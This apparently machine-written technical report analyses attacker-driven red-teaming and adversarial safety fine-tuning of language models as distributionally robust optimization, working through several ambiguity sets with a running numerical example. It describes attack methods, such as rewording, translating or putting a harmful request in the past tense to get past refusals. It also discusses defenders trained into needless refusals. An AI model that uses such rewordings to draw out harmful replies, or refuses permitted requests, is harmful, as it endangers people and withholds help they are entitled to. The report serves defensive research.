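# Attacker-generated prompts as an ambiguity set in distributionally robust fine-tuning of language models

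## Prompt distributions, attackers and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems in which the exact probabilities of future cases are unknown. It minimizes the worst average loss over a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, rather than the average loss under a single distribution. Developers of language models do something that looks similar. To make one model, the defender, safer, they train a second model, the attacker, to write prompts that draw harmful replies from the defender, and then fine-tune the defender on those prompts. The search for such prompts is called red-teaming. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads, describes combining automated red-teaming with this kind of training as common practice in industry and research.

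An attacker that generates prompts defines a probability distribution over prompts, and its training favours distributions on which the defender does badly. Fine-tuning the defender against the attacker therefore resembles worst-case training over some set of prompt distributions, called the ambiguity set. The amount of protection this gives depends on which distributions the set contains.

### Average loss and rare prompts

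Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on further examples. Here an example is a prompt x, and the loss ℓ_θ(x) measures how badly the defender with parameters θ does on it, for instance the probability that a judge rates its reply harmful. The prompts come from a nominal distribution p, such as a training set. The usual objective is the average loss under p:

min_θ E_{x∼p}[ℓ_θ(x)] = min_θ Σ_x p(x) ℓ_θ(x)

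Nobody can compute this average over every possible prompt, so training minimizes the mean loss over a finite sample, on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same distribution (Michel, 2021, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*).

This report uses a small invented example throughout. Under p, the defender meets four types of prompt. Type A can stand for everyday requests, B for harmful requests in plain words, and C and D for rarer harmful prompts that the defender handles badly. A fifth type, E, consists of reworded type B requests and never occurs under p.

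| Type | Nominal probability p | Loss ℓ | Contribution p × ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0180 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0090 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.0054 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| E | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 0.0333 |

Type A contributes more than half of the average loss, although the defender almost never fails on it. Halving the loss on A would lower the average by 0.009, ten times as much as repairing D completely. If repairing D raised the loss on A from 0.02 to 0.021, the average would not improve. Sampling adds to the problem because a random draw of 1,000 training prompts has a 37 percent chance of containing no D.

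Averages hide failures of this kind in real models too. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which a meaningless extra word nearly always appeared with one of the two labels. When trained on average loss, the classifier reached 95 percent average accuracy but only 2 percent on the worst of the groups defined by label and presence of the word.

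In deployment, the rare group may be people in distress. The German technology site heise reports in *ChatGPT*, its article on an OpenAI update, that about 0.01 percent of messages to ChatGPT indicate a condition such as psychosis or mania. Before the update, GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27 percent of these conversations. A 73 percent failure rate at a weight of 0.0001 adds only about 0.00007 to an average loss, though this estimate is rough because one figure counts messages and the other counts conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked on these cases directly with more than 170 mental health experts. According to heise, the rate of desired responses was 92 percent after the update.

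Even a rare type of prompt can arrive many times a day in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, type D would arrive a million times and produce 900,000 harmful replies.

### The attacker loop

An attacker searches for prompts that elicit harmful responses rather than relying on a sample to contain them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with introducing the idea of training one language model to red-team another. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely, with scores from a classifier of toxic text.

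In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each round begins with a seed prompt, an existing request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed, keeping its intent but changing its appearance. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A classifier then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The attacker earns reward for a harmful reply or for a refusal of a harmless request, and the defender receives the opposite reward. Reinforcement learning then updates both roles, which a single model plays in this system, before the next round.

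The harmless seeds are included because, if the loss counted only harmful replies, a defender that refused everything would have zero loss on every prompt distribution. For the objective to describe a usable model, ℓ must also count needless refusals as failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix benign requests into each batch and score the defender's answers to them for helpfulness. *MAGIC* (2026), another system of this type, uses equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

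Systems differ in which model they update and when. In the simplest systems, the defender stays frozen and only the attacker learns, producing prompts for later fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues start this way and then alternate, freezing each model while the other learns. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable, so in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* they train both models at once. They also don't make the attacker's reward the exact negative of the defender's. An attacker with that reward could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, and the defender would learn little from it. Their attacker instead earns reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the method less like worst-case training,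 where the adversary maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes.

OpenAI now runs this loop at production scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trains against a varied population of defenders, using about as much computation as the company spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI has used precursors of this attacker in training each production model since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, the attacker's prompts were only part of the training distribution, mixed with a wide range of ordinary capability and safety tasks.

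In the running example, suppose the attacker receives a seed of type B. The plain request succeeds 10% of the time. One of the rewordings the attacker tries, E, succeeds 95% of the time, and the reward makes E more frequent in later rounds. Fine-tuning on p alone would never have included E. Real models have similar weaknesses. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe that a model may refuse an elaborate optimized attack yet comply when someone translates the same request or puts it into the past tense. Their explanation is that adversarial training lowers the loss on its own training prompts, which are a poor sample of the ways people can phrase a request.

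The loop's output has a simple form. If ξ(s) is the probability of drawing seed s, and ρ(x|s) the probability that the attacker turns s into prompt x, then the defender meets prompts from

q(x) = Σ_s ξ(s) ρ(x|s)

Updating the attacker changes ρ, and with it q.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

The mathematics of choosing q adversarially is much older than language models. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Their survey places the method between two neighbours. Stochastic programming minimizes an average and trusts the distribution behind it. Robust optimization drops the probabilities and guards against the worst single case, which can make it far too cautious. The distributionally robust problem keeps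 the average but lets the distribution vary:

min_θ max_{q∈Q} E_{x∼q}[ℓ_θ(x)]

Q is the ambiguity set, which many machine learning papers call the uncertainty set. For a given θ, the inner maximization finds the distribution in Q on which the defender's average loss is highest. The outer minimization finds the θ with the lowest worst-case loss.

The appeal lies in a guarantee that takes one line to prove. Let q_dep be the distribution of prompts in deployment. If q_dep belongs to Q, then

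E_{x∼q_dep}[ℓ_θ(x)] ≤ max_{q∈Q} E_{x∼q}[ℓ_θ(x)]

because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. The developer does not have to know which member of Q deployment will turn out to be. But the inequality needs the true maximum. A search that stops at a merely bad distribution returns a number below the worst case, and the deployment loss may lie above that number. The guarantee also concerns an average. It allows individual prompts on which the defender fails every time, provided that no distribution in Q gives them much weight.

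To say what belongs in Q, one needs a way of comparing q with p. Suppose that the defender's users turn more hostile, so that A, B, C and D arrive with probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The average loss rises from 0.0333 to 0.101, with no change in the model. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which q raises or lowers the weight of a prompt; it is 50 for D and about 0.89 for A. With these ratios a developer can compute the loss under q from prompts that came from p, an identity on which Michel and colleagues build their method:

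E_{x∼q}[ℓ_θ(x)] = E_{x∼p}[(q(x)/p(x)) ℓ_θ(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence condenses the ratios into one number. It is the average of their logarithms under q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It equals zero when q and p are the same and grows as q moves weight towards prompts that are rare under p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the hostile mix is 0.20 nats from p.

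Both the identity and the divergence fail at type E. The support of a distribution is the set of prompts to which it gives positive probability, and the support of p ends at type D. If q gives E even a one-in-a-million probability, the likelihood ratio there has a zero denominator and the KL divergence is infinite.

This is one way for Q to be too small. At the extreme, if Q contains only p, the problem reduces to minimizing the average loss. A larger Q may contain every mixture of A, B, C and D and still leave out E. If all users who now send B switched to E, the average loss would rise to 0.110, and a bound computed from mixtures of the other four types need not cover that shift. *Closing the Distribution Gap* in effect criticizes sets that are too small in this sense.

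Q can be too large. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) warn in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an oversized set may contain distributions on which no model can do well. Some prompts read the same whether a nurse or a poisoner sends them, and a distribution concentrated on these keeps the worst-case loss high whatever the defender replies. Even without such prompts, a very large set can leave the objective unchanged when the model improves. If Q contains every distribution over A to E, the maximum puts all its weight on E and equals 0.95. Cutting the loss on D from 0.90 to zero then leaves the objective at 0.95. Michel et al. state the general requirement that Q should cover the test distributions of interest and that some single model should be able to achieve low loss on all of them.

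Training against a strong adversary can also make a model less useful. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) modifies existing adversarial training methods, which average the loss uniformly over attacks and so underweight rare, severe failures. It replaces the average with a worst case over a KL-based set. For one method on Mistral-7B, this change lowered the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtained a harmful reply, from 44 to 21 percent. On Llama-3-8B, one variant lowered the rate to zero, but the model's score on a test of 40 harmless queries dropped to 65 percent.

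Developers who know which groups of users or topics matter can specify Q directly. For example, *RobustDebias* (2026), which deals with social bias in language models, builds Q from mixtures of groups such as sentences with gendered or religious terms. Developers without this knowledge usually define Q as all distributions within some distance of p, and how distance is measured matters as much as how large it is. KL sets reweight the examples in the data, while Wasserstein sets, which are based on how far probability has to move, also let examples move to nearby ones (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so only Wasserstein sets could reach E.

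In all these cases, somebody specifies Q first and then looks for the worst distribution in it. Attacker training starts with the search and leaves Q unstated. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the standard reinforcement learning objective for an attacker, which is to maximize the expected toxicity of the defender's replies over the attacker's parameters, with no set or radius in the formula. But the attacker cannot produce every distribution of prompts. It starts from a particular language model and often from particular seeds, and Paulus and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a judge that rejects rewritings unfaithful to the seed. These limits implicitly define an ambiguity set, but we still need to know which set it is and whether it covers the prompts the defender will meet.

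## Sets that reweight existing prompts

The simplest ambiguity sets keep the prompts that occur under the nominal distribution p and vary only how often each one occurs. To build such a set, a developer chooses a price for changing a prompt's weight and a limit on the total. The price is a function f of the likelihood ratio, and its average under p is an f-divergence:

D_f(q‖p) = Σ_x p(x) f(q(x)/p(x))

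The function f must be convex, with f(1) = 0. A prompt that keeps its nominal weight then costs nothing, and the total cannot be negative. The ambiguity set is a ball, meaning all distributions within a radius κ of p:

Q = {q : D_f(q‖p) ≤ κ}

In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011) list nine divergences of this kind, which they call φ-divergences. Three choices of f are common in machine learning, and they differ most in how heavily they penalize large ratios.

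| Ball | f(t) | Resulting condition on q | Price of a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | Σ q log(q/p) ≤ κ | 361.5 |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | Σ (q − p)²/p ≤ κ | 9,801 |
| Capped ratio | 0 up to 1/α, infinite above | q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every x | 0 if α ≤ 0.01, otherwise infinite |

The penalty for reweighting a prompt by a given factor is proportional to its original probability p(x), so multiplying the weight of a rare prompt by 100 adds far less to the total penalty than doing the same to a common one.

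### The worst case in a KL ball

Suppose for now that the defender is fixed, so that ℓ(x) is a fixed number for each prompt. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find the worst distribution by optimizing over the likelihood ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) instead of over q. The adversary's problem becomes

maximize Σ_x p(x) r(x) ℓ(x)

subject to Σ_x p(x) r(x) log r(x) ≤ κ and Σ_x p(x) r(x) = 1

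The Lagrangian attaches a multiplier τ to the divergence limit and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

L = Σ p r ℓ − τ (Σ p r log r − κ) + λ (Σ p r − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives, for each prompt,

ℓ(x) − τ (log r(x) + 1) + λ = 0

The logarithm of the ratio is therefore ℓ(x)/τ plus a constant that is the same for all prompts. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the constant follows, and the worst distribution is

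q_τ(x) = p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/τ) / Z_τ, where Z_τ = E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)]

This is the exponential tilt of p. If one prompt's loss exceeds another's by the temperature τ, its likelihood ratio is larger by a factor of e, about 2.72, so a low τ produces large differences in weight.

An identity confirms that the tilt is a maximum and gives its value. Writing out KL(q‖q_τ) and rearranging yields, for every q,

E_q[ℓ] − τ KL(q‖p) = τ log Z_τ − τ KL(q‖q_τ)

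The last divergence is zero when q = q_τ and positive otherwise. So if a penalty of τ per nat replaces the fixed limit on divergence, the adversary's best choice is the tilt q_τ, and its best score is τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)]. Kuhn and colleagues present this result as a variational formula of Donsker and Varadhan from 1983.

The same identity connects the temperature to the radius. For any q in the ball, KL(q‖p) is at most κ, so E_q[ℓ] is at most τκ + τ log Z_τ, whatever positive τ one picks. The tightest of these bounds is exact:

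max_{KL(q‖p) ≤ κ} E_q[ℓ] = min_{τ > 0} {τκ + τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)]}

This follows from the derivative of the expression in braces with respect to τ, which is κ − KL(q_τ‖p). The derivative is zero when the tilted distribution q_τ lies on the edge of the ball, so at that temperature the bound equals the loss under a distribution in the ball. Hu and Hong identify one exception, which occurs when κ is at least log(1/p*), where p* is the nominal probability of the prompts with the highest loss. The adversary can then put all its weight on those prompts, and the minimizing temperature falls to zero.

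For fine-tuning, the formula replaces a minimum over θ of a maximum over q with a single minimization over θ and τ. Hu and Hong show that this joint problem is convex when the loss is convex in θ. A language model's loss is not convex in θ, so training may not reach the best θ. The formula for the worst case still holds at every θ, because E_q[ℓ] is linear in q. Zhang and colleagues use it this way in their adversarial training. The temperature that matches a given radius depends on the losses, so a fixed τ corresponds to a different κ as the defender improves.

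In the running example, take τ = 0.2.

| Type | p | exp(ℓ/0.2) | p × exp(ℓ/0.2) | Tilted weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.105 | 0.995 | 0.704 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.09 | 1.649 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.009 | 20.09 | 0.181 | 0.128 | 14.2 |
| D | 0.001 | 90.02 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 63.7 |
| Sum | 1 | | 1.414 | 1 | |

The average loss rises from 0.0333 to 0.159, and the tilted distribution lies 0.447 nats from p. The penalized score is 0.2 × log 1.414 = 0.069, which is also 0.159 − 0.2 × 0.447. For a ball of radius 0.447, the dual expression equals 0.159 at τ = 0.2. It gives valid but looser bounds of 0.178 at τ = 0.15 and 0.182 at τ = 0.3. The hostile mix of users from the previous section, at 0.20 nats, is in this ball, and its loss of 0.101 is below the 0.159 bound.

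### Chi-square and the worst one percent

For the chi-square ball, the increase in loss over the nominal average is E_p[(r − 1)(ℓ − E_p[ℓ])]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √κ times the standard deviation of the loss under p. The adversary reaches this limit by making r − 1 proportional to ℓ − E_p[ℓ], provided this makes no ratio negative. The ratio then rises linearly with the loss, whereas the KL adversary's ratio rises exponentially.

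In the example the standard deviation is 0.065, so at radius 1 the worst loss is 0.0333 + 0.0648 = 0.098. Type D's ratio there is only 14. The hostile mix multiplies D by 50, which puts the mix at a chi-square distance of 2.6, well outside the ball. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the mix's loss of 0.101, which is slightly above the worst loss inside the ball.

Capping the likelihood ratio at 1/α leads to a simpler adversary. It multiplies the probability of the worst prompts by 1/α, then does the same for the next worst, until the total probability reaches one. The result is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the nominal distribution p, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes the set as containing every subpopulation of size at least α. A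 distribution q belongs to the set exactly when p can be written as a mixture that gives q a weight of at least α.

With α = 0.01 the cap is 100. Types C and D together make up exactly 1% of the nominal distribution, so they take all the weight, 0.90 and 0.10, and the loss is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.63. This adversary also has a one-line dual, with a threshold η in place of the temperature:

CVaR_α = min_η {η + E_p[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α}

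At η = 0.1, for instance, it gives 0.1 + (0.009 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.8)/0.01 = 0.63. Only prompts with losses above the threshold contribute.

| Type | Nominal | KL, radius 0.447 | Chi-square, radius 1 | Ratio capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
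| Average loss | 0.0333 | 0.159 | 0.098 | 0.63 |

The choice of radius depends on the ball's purpose. Ben-Tal and colleagues treat the ball as a confidence region that should contain the true p with, say, 95% probability, given an estimate from N observations. For KL with m categories, the radius is then the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. With the four types and 100,000 logged prompts, this comes to 0.00004 nats. The hostile mix is about 5,000 times further away. Such a radius protects against errors in counting past users but gives almost no protection against a change in who the users are. Duchi and Namkoong are interested in such changes, so they hold the radius fixed as the data grow. They regard the right choice of f and radius as an open question, and suggest tuning both on the worst of several deliberately dissimilar subsets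 of the data.

### How much weight a rare failure can receive

Suppose that the defender fails on a set of prompts with total nominal probability v = 10⁻⁶. For each ball, we want to find the largest probability m that a distribution in the ball can give to these prompts. Because f is convex, we can reach a given m with the least divergence by multiplying the probabilities of all the failing prompts by m/v and those of all the others by (1 − m)/(1 − v). The problem therefore reduces to two outcomes, failure and everything else.

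With the ratio capped at 100, the answer is immediate: m = 100v = 0.0001.

For chi-square, the two terms add up to (m − v)²/v + (m − v)²/(1 − v), which equals (m − v)²/(v(1 − v)). Setting this equal to the radius κ gives

m = v + √(κ v (1 − v))

At κ = 1 this is almost exactly the square root of v, or 0.001. Under Duchi and Namkoong's definition of chi-square, which includes a factor of ½, a radius of 1 allows 0.0014.

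For KL the equation is

m log(m/v) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − v)) = κ

The equation has no closed-form solution, but trial and error quickly gives an approximate one. At m = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × log 95,000 = 1.089 and the second is −0.090, for a total of 0.999. Within a KL ball of radius 1, a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million can therefore come to occur on almost one in ten.

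| Nominal probability of failure | KL, radius 1 | Chi-square, radius 1 | Ratio capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| One in a billion | 0.059 | 0.00003 | 0.0000001 |

Making the failure a thousand times rarer reduces the KL adversary's share by little more than a third, because that equation depends on rarity only through its logarithm. The same change reduces the chi-square share by a factor of about 32 and the capped share by a factor of 1,000.

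A radius of 1 means different things in the two divergences, but that explains little of the gap. Hu and Hong cite the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), which places the chi-square ball of radius 1 inside a KL ball of radius 0.69. With the KL radius reduced from 1 to 0.69, the failure's probability can still reach 0.068.

Hu and Hong also tabulate how low the nominal failure probability must be to keep the worst-case probability at a given level. For a KL ball of radius 1, keeping the worst case at 10% requires a nominal probability of at most 1.76 in a million, and keeping it at 5% requires one below four in a hundred billion. To establish the 10% condition with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.7 million test prompts without a failure. Even a defender that rarely fails can miss this standard, so a developer who wants a bound that ordinary testing can support has to accept a smaller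 radius or a different kind of ball.

None of the three sets is the strongest in every case. If the adversary restricts p to a group of prompts S, every ratio inside the group is 1/p(S), and the KL divergence is log(1/p(S)). The KL ball of radius 1 therefore allows this for any group that makes up at least 37% of the nominal distribution. The chi-square ball of radius 1 requires at least half, and a cap of 100 requires only 1%. The cap thus lets the adversary put all the weight on a small group, but it can't raise any prompt above 100 times its nominal probability. The KL ball lets it raise a very rare prompt by more than that, but not put all the weight on a small group.

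### The charge of pessimism

None of these balls depends on what the prompts in a group have in common. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, the capped set with α = 0.01 contains the uniform distribution over every choice of 100 prompts, which is more than 10²⁴¹ groups. A few of these groups might correspond to real populations, such as people who write in a particular language. Nearly all mix unrelated prompts, and the adversary selects the group whose only common feature is that the defender did badly on its prompts. The bound of 0.63 in the example would be reached only if the traffic no longer included any ordinary requests or plainly worded harmful ones.

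Michel and colleagues call sets of this kind "overly pessimistic" on these grounds. They add that a developer often cannot impose even basic structure on the sets, such as letting the mix of prompts change while the correct answer to each prompt stays the same. A ball around labelled examples also contains distributions that concentrate on the mislabelled ones. In safety training, these would include replies that the judge wrongly scored as harmful, and a defender trained on them would become more cautious for no benefit. In Michel and colleagues' experiments, training against a learned adversary protected the worst group better than training against any of these three balls.

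Robust training can also end up favoring the same defender as ordinary training. Hu and Hong prove that when the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, any decision that minimizes the nominal failure probability also minimizes the worst-case failure probability over a KL ball. The two-outcome calculation above shows why, since m depends on the defender only through v. If the ball covers pairs of a prompt and a reply, and each pair counts as either harmful or not, robust training does not favor a defender that fails evenly over one that fails on a single group, because the adversary puts more weight on every failure, whichever prompt it came from. In the example, a KL ball of radius 0.447 over such pairs would raise the failure rate from 0.033 to about 0.31, compared with 0.159 when the ball covers prompts alone. A graded loss helps, and so does averaging over replies first. Averaging makes ℓ(x)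 the probability of a harmful reply to x, so the method can distinguish a prompt that fails nine times in ten from one that fails by bad luck.

These balls require only the training data, a function f and a radius. Duchi and Namkoong point out that methods for adapting to a new domain need data from that domain, and methods that protect groups need to know the groups. A developer often has neither before deployment. In simple cases, their approach still finds the right compromise between populations. They consider data from several populations with different means, where the task is to choose a single estimate. Minimizing the average loss gives the overall mean, which lies close to the largest population. As α shrinks to zero, minimizing CVaR gives the point that minimizes the largest distance to any population's mean, even though the method doesn't use information about which population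 each observation came from.

In one of their simulations, they trained classifiers on 100 examples and then tested them while gradually rotating the rule that determined the correct label. Ordinary average-loss training did best with no rotation, but the most robust setting did best under large rotations. They also state that the bound gives no guarantee about shifts milder than the worst one, for which ordinary training may be better.

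I think the pessimism objection is strongest when the radius is large and the developer knows something about likely users, since that knowledge then goes unused. The objection is weaker for attacks, because a hostile user does look for whatever prompts the defender fails on, and those prompts may have nothing else in common.

### Absolute continuity and the choice of nominal distribution

Reweighting can suffer from too few prompts as well as too many groupings. All three balls contain only distributions q that are absolutely continuous with respect to p, meaning that q gives zero probability wherever p does, so type E keeps a weight of zero at every radius.

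An f-divergence set can include prompts that p never produces only if f(t)/t has a finite limit as t grows, because each such prompt x adds q(x) times that limit to the divergence. For KL and chi-square, the quotient grows without limit. For total variation, which is half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)|, it tends to ½. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say that divergences with a finite limit can "pop" a scenario, giving it positive probability where it had none.

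A total variation ball of radius 0.05 would let the adversary move 5% of the weight from A to E, raising the average loss to 0.080. But total variation does not account for how plausible a new prompt is. Moving weight to E uses as much of the radius as moving it to a string of random characters, and the adversary can choose the worst string that exists. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature rules out such moves by adding absolute continuity as a separate condition, which confines the adversary to the nominal support. However, Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, argue that balls confined in this way give limited robustness when deployment brings inputs from outside that support.

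The reference distribution p is usually a finite dataset in which each of N rows has probability 1/N, so the ball contains only reweightings of those rows. Any prompt missing from the dataset has weight zero, even if users send it daily. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) cap the ratio of new to original probability at 1/α, so no row can weigh more than 1/(αN). If the ball is instead defined by KL divergence, 10,000 rows allow a maximum divergence of log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, reached by putting all the weight on one row. Increasing the radius beyond that adds no new distributions.

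Training in small batches narrows the set further, because the adversary can reweight only the rows in the current batch. Levy and colleagues prove that the batch value is, on average, no higher than the true worst case, and that for CVaR the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(αn) for batches of n rows. In the running example with α = 0.01 and batches of 32, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst prompt in the batch. Only 27% of batches contain a C or a D, and the average batch value is 0.24, far below 0.63. Levy and colleagues found the error negligible in their image-classification experiments, even for batches of 10, but it is harder to keep small when a defender's failures are rare and severe.

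A language model can serve as the nominal distribution instead. It assigns a positive probability to every possible next token, and so to every string up to its length limit, unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens. Absolute continuity then excludes almost nothing. Prompts of type E can receive more weight, but increasing their weight increases the KL divergence from the model. If the model generates such prompts once in a million samples, the calculation above shows that a distribution in a KL ball of radius 1 can give them a combined weight of up to 0.095.

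The three sets differ greatly in how much weight they let a single unlikely prompt receive. A prompt of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Giving it 1% of the weight requires a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats but a chi-square divergence of about 10⁴⁶, and a cap of 100 on the likelihood ratio limits its weight to 10⁻⁴⁸. When the nominal distribution is a language model, only the KL ball can give such a prompt meaningful weight at a practical radius.

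Finding the prompt is a separate problem. The tilt and its normalizing constant are averages over all the strings the model could write, and a developer who estimates them from samples is again reweighting a finite list. A thousand prompts sampled from the model in this example have a 0.1% chance of including E. If the sample doesn't include E, the estimated worst case gives it no weight.

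## Sets that move prompts to nearby prompts

A Wasserstein ball can reach type E because it lets the adversary move probability from any prompt to any other. The farther apart the two prompts are, the less probability the adversary can move between them.

The definition starts from a ground cost c(x, x'), the cost of moving one unit of probability from prompt x to prompt x'. Leaving probability where it is costs nothing. A transport plan π(x, x') lists how much probability goes from each x to each x'. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns p into q:

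W_c(p, q) = min_π Σ_{x,x'} π(x, x') c(x, x')

subject to Σ_{x'} π(x, x') = p(x) and Σ_x π(x, x') = q(x')

The ambiguity set again contains every distribution q within a radius κ of p, now measured by the Wasserstein distance. Computer scientists also call this the earth mover's distance, since it measures the least work needed to reshape one set of piles of earth into another.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016) give an example with photographs in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. A poor camera records an image with too little contrast, and the developer wants a ball around the recorded image that includes the true one. Each image is represented by the number of pixels in each of 256 shades of grey. In KL divergence, the true image is 5.05 from the recorded one, while a version too dark to show much detail is only 2.33 away, so any KL ball that includes the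 true image also includes the dark one. Wasserstein distance puts them in the opposite order, with the true image at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0. KL compares the weight of each shade only with the weight of the same shade, so it does not account for the similarity between shade 100 and shade 101. For the same reason, it does not account for the similarity between a request and its rewording.

### Replacing each prompt with its worst neighbour

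Searching over all transport plans looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual with a single unknown, the price λ per unit of cost:

max_{W_c(p,q) ≤ κ} E_q[ℓ] = min_{λ ≥ 0} {λκ + E_{x∼p}[max_{x'} (ℓ(x') − λc(x, x'))]}

Inside the expectation, the adversary replaces each prompt x drawn from p with the x' that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the move. Most prompts stay unchanged when the penalty has a high weight, but with a weight of zero the adversary replaces every prompt with the one that has the highest loss.

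One direction of the proof is short. If a plan costs at most κ, then for any λ

E_q[ℓ] = Σ π(x, x') ℓ(x') ≤ λκ + Σ π(x, x') (ℓ(x') − λc(x, x'))

and replacing each bracket by its maximum over x' can only raise the right-hand side. The harder direction shows that the best λ leaves no gap. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, reduced the problem to a finite one under certain conditions, but for data that are vectors in a convex region of space, which text is not. Gao and Kleywegt proved the dual for far more general spaces, and so, independently and within days, did Blanchet and Murthy (2016) in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. Their versions cover a discrete set such as all strings up to some length.

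For the running example, suppose that moving probability from B to E costs 1 per unit and that every other move costs at least 10. Moving from B to E then raises the loss most per unit of cost, so with a radius of 0.05 the adversary moves 0.05 of B's 0.09 to E. Each unit moved raises the loss by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the worst-case loss is 0.0333 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0758. The dual gives the same value. At λ = 0.85, a type B prompt yields 0.10 whether it stays or moves to E, and moving a prompt of any other type gains nothing, so the bound is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.0333 = 0.0758.

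| Type | Nominal | KL, radius 0.447 | Wasserstein, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | 0.0333 | 0.159 | 0.0758 |

The whole rise comes from type E, and no KL ball around p contains a distribution that gives E any weight. But the Wasserstein ball excludes the hostile mix of users from the first section. That mix moves a tenth of the traffic from everyday requests to other types, at a transport cost of at least 10 per unit, so it lies at least 1 from p, twenty times the radius. Its loss of 0.101 is well above 0.0758. A developer who expects both new wordings and new users needs a set that allows both.

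The worst case splits only type B. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst case exists for N data points, there is one that uses at most N + 1 points. In it, each data point stays where it is or moves to a single place, except that one may be split between two places to use up the rest of the budget.

The division disappears when the developer fixes the penalty weight λ and drops the radius, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Their algorithm draws a training example x, searches for the x' with the highest ℓ(x') − λc(x, x'), and takes a gradient step on the loss at x'. In the running example, a λ slightly below 0.85 moves all of B to E, and a λ above 0.85 moves nothing. For inputs made of real numbers, such as images, Sinha and colleagues show that the search is easy if the loss is smooth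 and λ is large, because the penalty then outweighs the curvature of the loss and the search objective has a single peak. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. The loss is not smooth in this sense over text, because no prompt lies halfway between two words.

### Adversarial training as a special case

Ordinary adversarial training also replaces each training example with a bad neighbour, but it sets a limit ε on each move separately:

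min_θ E_{x∼p}[max_{d(x,x') ≤ ε} ℓ_θ(x')]

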